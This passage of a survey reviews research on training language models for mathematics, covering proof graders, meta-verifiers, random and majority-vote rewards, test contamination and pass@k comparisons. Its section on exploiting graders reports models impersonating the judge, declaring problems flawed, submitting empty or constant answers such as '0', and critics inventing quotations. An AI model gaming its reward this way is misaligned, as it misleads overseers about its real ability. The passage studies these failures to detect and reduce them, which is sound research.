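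Developers can also train a grader with reinforcement learning. For *ProofVerifier* (earlier called Proof-RM), Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 20,904 proofs labelled valid or invalid. They kept a label only if five judgements by three language models all agreed, and had people check samples from each type of proof. This took under 100 hours of human work instead of an estimated 1,200. On 238 proofs labelled by people, training raised the accuracy of a grader with 8 billion parameters from 71.6% to 76.8%, and that of one with 32 billion from 72.5% to 82.4%. Accepting every proof would have scored 59%.

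The graders also learned shortcuts during this training. Guessing "valid" or "invalid" earns the reward half the time if the two are equally common, regardless of the explanation. GRPO's division by length reinforced short reports that accepted the proof without much checking, while weighting every token equally, as in DAPO, encouraged long, repetitive reports. Yang and colleagues mixed the two weightings. They also had another model withhold the reward from reports with loops, self-interruptions or unsupported verdicts, because the grader often degenerated within 5 to 10 training steps once such reports became visible.

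### DeepSeekMath-V2: checking the grader's objections

A correct mark doesn't guarantee that the grader found the actual fault. DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek-AI released in November 2025, addresses this with a second check. Shao and colleagues trained it in stages:

1. Experts marked sample proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). A grader learned to list a proof's faults and give a mark. Its reward was 1 minus the distance between its mark and the experts' mark.
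2. This left a loophole. The grader could give a flawed proof the right mark, invent the faults, and still earn full reward. Experts therefore scored the grader's reports as well, and a meta-verifier learned from those scores to judge whether the faults were real and justified the mark. The developers then multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's score.
3. A proof writer, which started from the trained grader, learned to write a proof and then assess it. The grader marked the proof, and the meta-verifier's criteria applied to the self-assessment.

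If s is the grader's mark, s′ is the writer's mark for its own proof, and m is the quality of the self-assessment, the writer's reward is

R = 0.76 s + 0.24 (1 − |s′ − s|) m

provided that the response has the required format. With a perfect self-assessment score, m = 1, this gives:

| Grader's mark | Writer's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
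| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model receives a higher reward for admitting a flaw in its proof than for denying it, and a still higher reward for fixing it. Without the reward's second term, the model tended to label its own proofs correct even when the grader easily found flaws in them.

After the second stage, the meta-verifier's average score for the quality of the grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grader's marks were as accurate as before. Training had rewarded the grader for scoring well on the same kind of check, so part of the rise could come from exploiting the check rather than writing better reports.

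As the writer improved, the grader needed harder examples. Shao and colleagues had the grader produce many reports on each new proof and had the meta-verifier check the objections. They gave a proof the lowest mark that enough confirmed reports supported, or a 1 if the meta-verifier confirmed no objections. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This procedure replaced all human labelling in the last two rounds of training.

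For competition problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs, graded each 64 times, and revised the best ones using the criticisms. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 gradings, for up to 16 rounds. Experts judged that it fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. These marks were unofficial, and the 2024 problems had been public for about a year, so they may have been in its training data. The scores also combine the effects of training and a very large search.

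In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) used a similar method, with nearly the same reward but no self-assessment term. Their system officially scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal threshold. They also compared versions of their model on 30 other problems, with each version writing, grading and revising its own proofs. A jury of three other language models gave the version trained on graded proofs 180 out of 210, compared with 162 for the model before that training.

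### QED-Nano: rubric rewards for a small model

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, used graded proofs as rewards to train Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model with only 4 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, then used GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem. The training problems came from a set of about 5,000 olympiad-style problems. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model from OpenAI, graded the proofs.

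| Version | IMO-ProofBench (proofs) | ProofBench (proofs) | IMO-AnswerBench (final answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After fine-tuning | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |
| With a large search added | 56.9% | 62.6% | 76.5% |

On IMO-ProofBench, almost all of the gain from training came from imitating the larger model. Reinforcement learning added only half a point, which is within the noise. On other tests, reinforcement learning added about 12 points on ProofBench and 10 on final-answer problems, although the training had included no answer-only problems. Gemini 3 Pro marked the proofs in these tests, while GPT-OSS-20B graded them in training, so the gains are less likely to come from quirks of the training grader. The search raised scores further but used about 22 times as many tokens on IMO-ProofBench.

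Qu and colleagues also compared graders. They measured errors after subtracting the average mark for each problem, as GRPO does, so a grader wasn't penalized for being equally generous to every solution. Telling the grader to follow the marking scheme strictly, instead of giving it a simple prompt, reduced the average error from 1.56 to 1.21 points. A grader six times larger was barely better. Adding a reference solution to the marking scheme slightly increased the error, from 1.19 to 1.26. In Ma and colleagues' tests, adding one also made Gemini 2.5 Pro less accurate, but it helped o3.

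Fine-tuning often led the model to repeat itself for hundreds of thousands of tokens, especially when its proof was wrong, even though the training examples were at most 45,000 tokens long. Early in reinforcement learning, about 60% of rollouts hit the length limit. Reinforcement learning reduced this problem, and did so faster when the model was trained to repeatedly write part of a solution, summarise its progress and continue from the summary. In a single pass, models trained with and without this method did about equally well, but the model trained with it gained more from extra rounds.

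### Learning to exploit the grader

A model can earn higher marks by writing better proofs or by exploiting its grader's mistakes, and the reward alone doesn't show which it has done. In a Google DeepMind study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model against a weaker judge that decided whether each solution's answer was correct. They used problems with known final answers but withheld those answers from the judge, so they could measure accuracy separately from reward. The reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, to use authoritative language and to declare problems flawed. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions included impersonation. The judge's reports shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

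Whether a model learns to exploit a flaw in its judge depends on how often the model already produces outputs that exploit it and how hard the problems are, as well as on the judge. In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model against judges that sometimes accept empty answers, such as a lone bracket. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model to produce such answers occasionally. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the first trick to spread was the one with the highest product of the model's initial rate of using it and the judge's rate of accepting it. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the trick in only six of these runs. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an accepted trick is often the only success in its group of sampled answers and so gets a large advantage. These were final-answer problems, but the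 same arithmetic applies to proofs under GRPO, and olympiad problems are hard for most models.

Proof problems have no answer key to reveal when a model is exploiting its grader, so researchers need another judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used a stronger model as that judge on general tasks and found severe reward hacking in models trained against judges that didn't reason before scoring. When the training judges did reason, the stronger model's marks rose as well. Qu and colleagues had an experienced evaluator read a sample of QED-Nano's proofs and found no clear sign of reward hacking. The evaluator mostly agreed with Gemini 3 Pro's marks, which were occasionally a little high. One proof that Gemini had marked highly contained an algebraic error and too many gaps, but other models had often tried similar approaches to the same problem.

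Training the grader more doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved graders' scores on proofs but not their precision on final-answer problems (*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, 2025). They conclude that current graders often reward style or procedure rather than valid mathematics.

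Kenton and colleagues had some success with debate, in which the same model also plays a critic. The critic criticises each solution before the judge decides, and gets a higher reward when the judge rejects the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with answer matching, and stayed high for much more of the training. But the critic learned to exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length, and against a weaker judge it invented quotations from the solution. Two simpler remedies, having the judge compare pairs of solutions and making the model write numbered steps, did worse than no remedy.

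Requiring several graders to agree reduces false acceptances but causes many correct proofs to be rejected. Moshkov and colleagues accepted a proof during their search only if all 16 gradings by two versions of their model gave full marks. On a test set weighted towards difficult cases, this rule accepted 1.1% of incorrect proofs and rejected 81.3% of correct ones. A search can still revise a rejected proof, but in training the same rule would deny reward to most correct proofs.

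Graders can also agree on a wrong score when they all miss the same error. At the 2026 IMO, both the panel and a separate jury of models from three other companies gave credit to NVIDIA's proofs for Problems 3 and 6, but the official graders gave each proof only one point. In the earlier tests, three versions of NVIDIA's model graded one proof 24 times in total and gave it full marks every time, even though it relied on a false claim about symmetry and a counterexample disproved its result.

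## Experiments with wrong, random or minimal rewards

Some researchers have deliberately made rewards inaccurate to find out how much of a model's improvement depends on accurate ones. They keep the model, the problems and the training method the same, replace the reward with a worse one, and measure the improvement that remains. If a model still improves when a coin flip decides its rewards, information about which answers are correct cannot have caused the improvement.

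The coin-flip reward works like a placebo in a drug trial. But subtracting its gain from the gain from rewarding correct answers doesn't show exactly how much correctness contributed, because both rewards may correct the same fault in the model, and training can correct a fault only once.

### Five rewards for one model

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that its developer, Alibaba, had specialised in mathematics. It scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. After 300 steps, the results were:

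| Reward | A rollout earns 1 if… | MATH-500 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | its answer matches the stored one | 78.5% | 29.1 |
| Majority answer | its answer matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 76.5% | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | its answer matches a majority answer known to be wrong | 73.5% | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin flip says so | 70.8% | 21.4 |
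| Format only | it contains an answer box with anything in it | 63.2% | 13.8 |

Only the random reward carries no information. The incorrect answers that earned rewards were ones the model often gave. Shao and colleagues suggest that many were close to the right answer, so a rollout needed mostly correct reasoning to match one. It also had to state a readable answer to earn the reward. Changing the probability of a random reward from 50% to 70%, 30% or even 0.1% still led to gains of 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds.

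On AIME 2024, correct rewards added 15.3 points and random ones 10.2. But on the 2025 exam, which was written after all the models' training data had been collected, correct rewards had a clear lead. The other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, which is little more than one problem at most.

The effect also depended on the model. OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved significantly only with correct rewards. Random and incorrect rewards almost never helped Meta's Llama models and sometimes made them worse. Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose counterpart of the mathematics model, clearly improved with every reward except the random one.

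### How random rewards can change a model

The average update from a coin-flip reward should be zero, but Shao and colleagues propose that GRPO's clipping makes it nonzero. Within the clipping range, updates that raise and lower a token's probability cancel on average. Above 1.2 times the token's old probability, clipping removes the updates that would raise it further, and below 0.8 times, it removes those that would lower it further.

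Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reasoning or Memorization?* why clipping favours likely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to cross the upper limit, which is impossible, so clipping can only push its probability up. A token with a probability of 0.5 can leave its range of 0.4 to 0.6 on either side, so clipping's upward and downward effects roughly cancel. Training therefore strengthens whatever the model already tends to do.

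One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is writing Python code in its solutions and then generating the output itself, since it cannot run the code. It did this in 65% of its MATH-500 solutions before training. Those solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for solutions in prose alone. Training with random rewards gradually raised the share of solutions with code to 95.6%. Averaged across the rewards, problems on which the model switched from prose to code accounted for 58% of its gain. Making the model begin by saying it would use Python raised its score by 15 points even before this training.

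Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92% of its solutions and was right less often with it (39.9%) than without it (61.5%). Rewarding correct, majority-vote or incorrect answers made the model use code less often, and the switch to prose accounted for nearly all of the gain in accuracy.

The role of clipping is less certain than that of the coding habit. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, but results varied widely between runs, and some runs still improved by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, describes a rival view in which the bias from clipping is too small to matter and stronger models gain because fewer of their randomly rewarded solutions are wrong. The review considers the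 question open.

### Training on a single problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, kept the reward but reduced the training set to one problem. Each training step used 128 copies of the problem and eight rollouts per copy. Training on one geometry problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500 and from 17.6% to 35.7% on average across six benchmarks. Training on 1,209 problems gave almost the same scores, 73.6% and 35.9%. They used test scores to choose the best saved version of each model, so these figures are slightly optimistic.

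Another problem that worked well asks for the wind speed that produces a certain pressure on a sail. The last step is to find the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.70, but the stored answer is 12.8. The untrained model could already do nearly all of this, answering 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of attempts and 12.8 in 6.3%. Learning the mathematics in this problem can therefore account for little of the improvement on other problems.

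Wang and colleagues then varied the reward for the sail problem:

| Training | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| Stored answer, 12.8 | 74.8% |
| More accurate answer, 12.7 | 73.4% |
| Wrong answer that the model can guess, 4 | 57.0% |
| Wrong answer that the model never gives | 64.4% |
| No reward, only a term that raises entropy | 63.4% |

In 20 steps, the entropy term alone produced 27 of the roughly 39 points gained with the stored answer. Rewarding the guessable wrong answer was worse than giving no reward.

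Models that started without the same faults gained less. Training on the sail problem raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average on the six benchmarks by only 1.5 points, and training on the full set raised it by 2.3. A model already distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained 6.9 points from the same problem, which fell further short of the full set's gain than it did with the Qwen models.

### Rewarding the majority answer

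Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), trained models directly on test questions without using the answers. For each question, the model writes 64 solutions, and its most common answer serves as the correct one. The vote is repeated throughout training, so the target can improve with the model. Some of the results were:

| Model | AIME 2024, before → after | MATH-500, before → after |
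|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% → 15.8% | 32.7% → 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8% → 0% | 40.8% → 51.0% |

Shao and colleagues tried the method on ten models and often found no gain outside the Qwen family, so its success on other models may depend on the settings.

On AIME 2024, the majority answer was right for only 37% of the problems at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues explain this as a "lucky hit". If the model's wrong answers are scattered, most of them differ from the majority answer and correctly receive a reward of 0, even when the majority answer is wrong.

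Even with 92% of rewards correct, training can favor a wrong answer. Suppose that 5 of 100 solutions share a wrong answer, 3 are right, and the other 92 all have different wrong answers. The majority answer is wrong, but 92 of the 100 rewards are correct. Training then makes the 5 wrong solutions more likely and the 3 right ones less likely. In the terms used earlier for verifier errors, a + b is above 1, so the update points the wrong way. Any improvement on such a problem has to come from training on other problems.

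Rewarding a model for matching its own majority vote can help only while that vote is more accurate than a typical single attempt, according to *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025). *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under this reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer tends to 1 whether or not that answer is right. The results in *Mirage or Method?* (2025) fit this pattern. On a task where Qwen2.5-7B started at 1.5%, the method raised its score only to 1.8%, but on two tasks where it started higher, it gained more than 20 points. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes problems that a model's majority vote got right before training but that the model failed to solve afterward.

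With longer training, a model can learn to earn the majority-voting reward by giving the same answer to every question, since it then always agrees with itself. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), accuracy under this reward rose briefly and then fell almost to zero, while the reward quickly reached its maximum. The model had learned to put 0 in the answer box even when its working was right. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports the same behaviour in a model trained on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated that 68.4 grams were needed, but gave 0 as its final answer and earned full reward.

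### Had the models already seen the test?

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5 had memorised many of the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question with "2²⁴ a perfect nth power?" and correctly answered 7.

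Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems in LiveMathBench, a set released after the model, in May 2025, and answered 2% of them. It completed 20% of the problems from AIME 2024 but none from AIME 2025, the exam on which random rewards had helped little. This is strong evidence that the model's training data contained many of the older problems.

It is harder to show that memory explains the gains from random rewards. Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems, which no model could have seen, such as

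45² − (94/6) / ((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81²

The answer is about 8586.0004. Models rarely get such decimals exactly right, so the correct reward gave partial credit:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(absolute error, 1) − 0.5 × min(relative error, 1)

An answer of 8586 earns almost 1, and 8600 earns about 0.5. With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, and these faded on ten-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers instead of right ones quickly ruined performance.

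Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main cause of the gains on MATH-500. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes a similar explanation, in which such training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. But the arithmetic problems are not just newer than MATH-500. They also need long, precise calculation, and the correct reward gave partial credit while the random one was all or nothing. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it could not have done by recalling answers alone. It may also have memorised types of problem and ways of solving them.

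### Understated starting scores

A reported gain can also look large because the untrained model's score was underestimated. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers, including *Spurious Rewards* and the one on single-problem training. In most of them, the scores given for the untrained models were well below the official or independently measured results. In several, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model does when tested properly.

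Published MATH-500 scores for untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B vary widely with the test conditions. Zuo and colleagues report 46.7%, Shao and colleagues 49.4%, and Wang and colleagues 51.0%. *CircuitLens* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports 66.8%, and a gain of only about one to four points from training with correct rewards. Measured from 66.8%, the random-reward model's 70.8% would be a gain of 4 points and the correct-reward model's 78.5% a gain of about 12, while the format-only model's score would be a decline. These comparisons are rough because the test conditions also affect the trained models' scores.

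Prompts explain part of the difference. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the fixed text that marks out a conversation, greatly lowered the scores of Qwen base models, which had not learned to use it. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to the score it would have had without the template.

The untrained models often failed for reasons unrelated to mathematics. Wang and colleagues show one response that copies out the question, repeats the word "Highlight" and never gives an answer. In tests by Zuo and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium ones. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training on the easiest problems, it solved 71.2% of them in an average of 624 tokens. A model limited only by its mathematical ability would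 have done best on the easiest problems from the start, so much of this gain probably came from learning to finish and state an answer.

### Random rewards on new problems

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains from random rewards on problems that could not have leaked into the training data. The study trained successive saved versions of OLMo-2-7B on synthetic arithmetic word problems. Early versions barely improved even with correct rewards, and later ones improved only with correct rewards. For versions saved after the start of mid-training, a stage with more high-quality and task-specific text, some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy.

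Mao and colleagues then trained two versions of the model, one from the end of the first training stage and one from shortly after the start of mid-training, on identical rollouts with identical random rewards. When the later version generated the rollouts, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average over 16 runs and the later version gained 13.7. The accuracy of the rollouts cannot explain this difference, because both versions learned from the same ones.

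Another test replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best score from 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, scores stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model could not have learned any mathematics from meaningless questions, so training must have made it better at using what it already knew.

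The best runs exaggerate the effect of random rewards. With rollouts from the earlier version, the later version rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run, but its average gain was 4.5 points. Picking out the best run also requires checking against correct answers, which reintroduces the information that random rewards lack.

### Why correct rewards still matter

In the February 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues are more cautious about their own result, writing that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models do not reflect "genuine capability improvements". Their experiments cast doubt on studies that tested a new reward only on Qwen2.5 models and older benchmarks, since almost any reward could have produced a gain with those models and benchmarks.

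Rewarding correct answers did more than strengthen an existing habit. With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code more often at first, then less as its prose solutions became more accurate. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any solution containing the word "python", the format reward stopped helping, but the correct-answer reward still produced gains. Rewarding incorrect answers also still improved scores on MATH-500, though it helped less on harder tests, so code was not the only habit involved.

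These runs were also short, from a few dozen to about 2,000 steps, and most used small models with obvious faults at the start. Once a model has learned to finish its answers and put them in a box, it needs a signal that separates better solutions from worse ones to keep improving, and a random reward doesn't provide one. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using random rewards as a control and testing several model families, which would show how much of a reported gain depends on that signal.

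## Comparing trained and base models over many attempts

Accuracy rises whether training sharpens a model's existing abilities or expands them, so a higher score doesn't show which happened. Pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, is better evidence when k is large. If a trained model solves problems that its base model misses in hundreds of attempts, training has probably added new abilities. If the base model catches up when given enough attempts, training has mostly increased how often the model finds solutions it could already produce.

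Accuracy and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 1%. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and B never. Averaged over the two problems, the results are:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 10 | 37% | 50% |
| 18 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for anyone who wants a single answer, but it no longer solves problem B. On a graph of pass@k against k, the two models' curves cross at 18 attempts.

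### The crossing curves

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found such crossings on all six mathematics benchmarks they tried: GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. Most of their trained models came from a project that had applied GRPO, with a reward for correct answers only, to Llama-3.1-8B and to Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They also tested Oat-Zero-7B and the 32-billion-parameter DAPO model, which had high AIME scores. Trained and base models received the same prompts, without worked examples, and could use up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. The researchers plotted the curves up to 128 attempts on some benchmarks and 1,024 on others.

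The trained models always led at one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the two strongest trained models started nearly 30 points ahead and still fell behind. The Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, while the trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

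Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and kept 821 others for testing:

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

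Most of the accuracy gain on test problems came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised accuracy by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the test problems, and test pass@256 fell by more than 4 points. With 128 problems per step, 450 steps amount to about 29 passes through the same 2,000 problems, so overtraining on a small set may explain much of the loss. Three of the five alternatives to GRPO scored slightly above the base model's test pass@256 of 69.1%, and all five fell between 67.0% and 69.7%.

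Falling entropy explains only part of the gap. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Sampling 32 rollouts per problem in training instead of 8 also helped a little. Adding a small penalty for drifting from the base model left accuracy about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably.

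### Did the base model really solve them?

Lucky guesses can make a base model look capable over many attempts, especially on AIME. Yue and colleagues therefore read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, each model had solved 25 such problems. The base model reasoned soundly at least once on 24 of its 25, and the trained model on 23.

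The researchers first removed 12 AIME 2024 problems whose answers the model could occasionally guess without working. Of the hardest problems that remained, the base model had solved seven. Its solutions included a sound one for five of these problems but not for the sixth, and the seventh was unclear. The trained model had solved six, four of them soundly. These counts show that the base model can solve some hard problems properly, but they are too small to show which model can solve more.

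Judging soundness by hand is also error-prone. One of the two base-model solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct contains two addition errors. It is for the problem about residents who own four items, on which the DAPO model had identified its answer of 54.75 as impossible. The solution adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. Both totals are 100 too low, so the errors cancel when it subtracts one from the other, and it reaches the right answer, 73.

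Yue and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

A text's perplexity under a model is lower when the model gives its tokens higher probabilities. If every token has a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2. For two AIME problems, one study took 16 solutions from a trained model and computed their perplexity under the base model. Their perplexities matched the lower part of the range for the base model's own solutions. The study concludes that the base model was already likely to write what the trained model writes.

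Results on two problems are weak evidence for that conclusion, and an average over tokens can hide the steps that matter. Suppose a solution of 1,000 tokens includes three decisive tokens that the base model gives a probability of 1% each. The solution is a million times less likely than it would be if those tokens were certain, but its perplexity is only 1.4% higher. The test shows that the trained model's writing is typical of the base model, but it cannot rule out a few important choices that the base model would rarely make.

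Yue and colleagues got a different result with distillation. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, the distilled model's curve stayed well above the base model's at every k. They infer that a model can learn new ways of reasoning by imitating a stronger teacher, while RLVR only changes how often it uses the ones it already has. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself learned partly by reinforcement learning, so the comparison concerns what a small model can learn from its own attempts, not the limits of reinforcement learning in general.

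### Counting only sound solutions

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that lucky guesses cause the crossing on hard problems. In one of their examples, about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the base model assumed that the rhombus was a square and made a further error about its centre, but still got the right answer, 480.

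Wen and colleagues' measure, CoT-pass@k, uses the same estimator as pass@k but counts an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. They used a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to judge each solution three times. They report results for solutions that passed at least once, at least twice, or all three times, and they checked some of the judgements by hand.

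They applied CoT-pass@k to the 32-billion-parameter DAPO model and its base. The base model caught up under ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead under CoT-pass@k on AIME 2024 and 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger on the 2025 exam, which was too recent to be in the base model's training data.

The advantage did not extend to every test. On MATH-500 and AMC 2023, the base model could solve nearly every problem with sound reasoning if given enough attempts. On Minerva, training did not improve results even when only sound solutions counted. Wen and colleagues attribute this to differences between Minerva, which has many physics problems and free-form answers, and the DAPO training problems, which were all mathematical with whole-number answers. Free-form answers are also harder to guess, so guessing is a poor explanation for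 the 9-point lead that Yue and colleagues found on Minerva. A 7-billion-parameter model that had been distilled before its reinforcement learning also showed no clear gain at large k on either AIME.

The judge may also favour the trained model. The judge's instructions list missing steps and incomplete justification as errors, so it may reject a terse solution whose reasoning is sound. Judging three times doesn't correct for this, because the same judge is likely to repeat the mistake.

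Wen and colleagues also prove a theorem about why a final-answer reward can improve reasoning that it never examines. Let p be the probability that the model's reasoning on a problem is sound. Let α be the chance of a right answer after sound reasoning and β the chance after unsound reasoning. The theorem has three premises:

1. Sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does, so α is greater than β.
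2. The group of rollouts contains both right and wrong answers.
3. The group is large enough for its average reward to be close to the true average.

If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average GRPO advantages are then

sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

unsound reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

Suppose the model reasons soundly 20% of the time, and that sound reasoning reaches the correct answer with probability α = 0.9 and unsound reasoning with probability β = 0.1. The average reward is then 0.26 and its standard deviation σ is about 0.44, so sound solutions get an average advantage of +1.46 and unsound ones get −0.36. Wen and colleagues conclude that sound reasoning becomes more common with each update.

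That conclusion holds for averages, but a particular faulty method still earns a positive advantage if it always reaches the right answer, for example by recalling the answer and inventing a derivation. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model answered many training problems correctly almost every time after 400 steps, but on a typical one of these problems, only about 70% of the correct answers had sound reasoning. Since every rollout earned full reward, training could no longer remove the unsound reasoning.

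The theorem also provides little evidence that training expands the range of problems a model can solve. It requires the model to produce some sound solutions already, because if p is zero there is nothing to reinforce. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it gives no guarantee for problems outside the training set. Their evidence for expansion in mathematics comes from the AIME results, which depend on the judge. They also have evidence from programming problems, where running the code replaces the judge.

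### Larger models and longer training

Whether the curves cross may depend on model size. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models on 92,000 problems from six fields, including mathematics, code and logic. On AIME 2024, the curves for the 7-billion-parameter base and trained models crossed at 64 attempts. With 32 billion parameters, the trained model stayed ahead throughout. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a stronger base model finds new lines of reasoning more easily during training.

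Size cannot be the whole explanation, because the DAPO model started from the same 32-billion-parameter base and its curve did cross the base model's on the same exam. The training data and sampling also differed. Cheng and colleagues' standard settings sample only from the most probable tokens that together make up 70% of the probability, while Yue and colleagues used 95%. Discarding unlikely tokens removes rare solutions, which a base model needs to catch up.

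Another objection is that most runs are too short. The ProRL researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on several kinds of task. According to Cheng and colleagues, the model found strategies that its base model could not reach even with extensive sampling, mainly in areas where the base model was weak. Wen and colleagues report that the ProRL researchers also acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

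Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, built a harder test of this claim. From 53,682 school-level competition problems, they kept those with whole-number answers that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had failed 16 times. To exclude wrong answer keys, they required one of two much stronger models to reproduce the stored answer. They then gave 21 small models 1,024 attempts at each remaining problem. At least one model failed every attempt on each of 181 problems, and all 11 base models did so on 41. A language model rated the problems' median difficulty at 4 out of 10, so they are not exceptionally hard for people.

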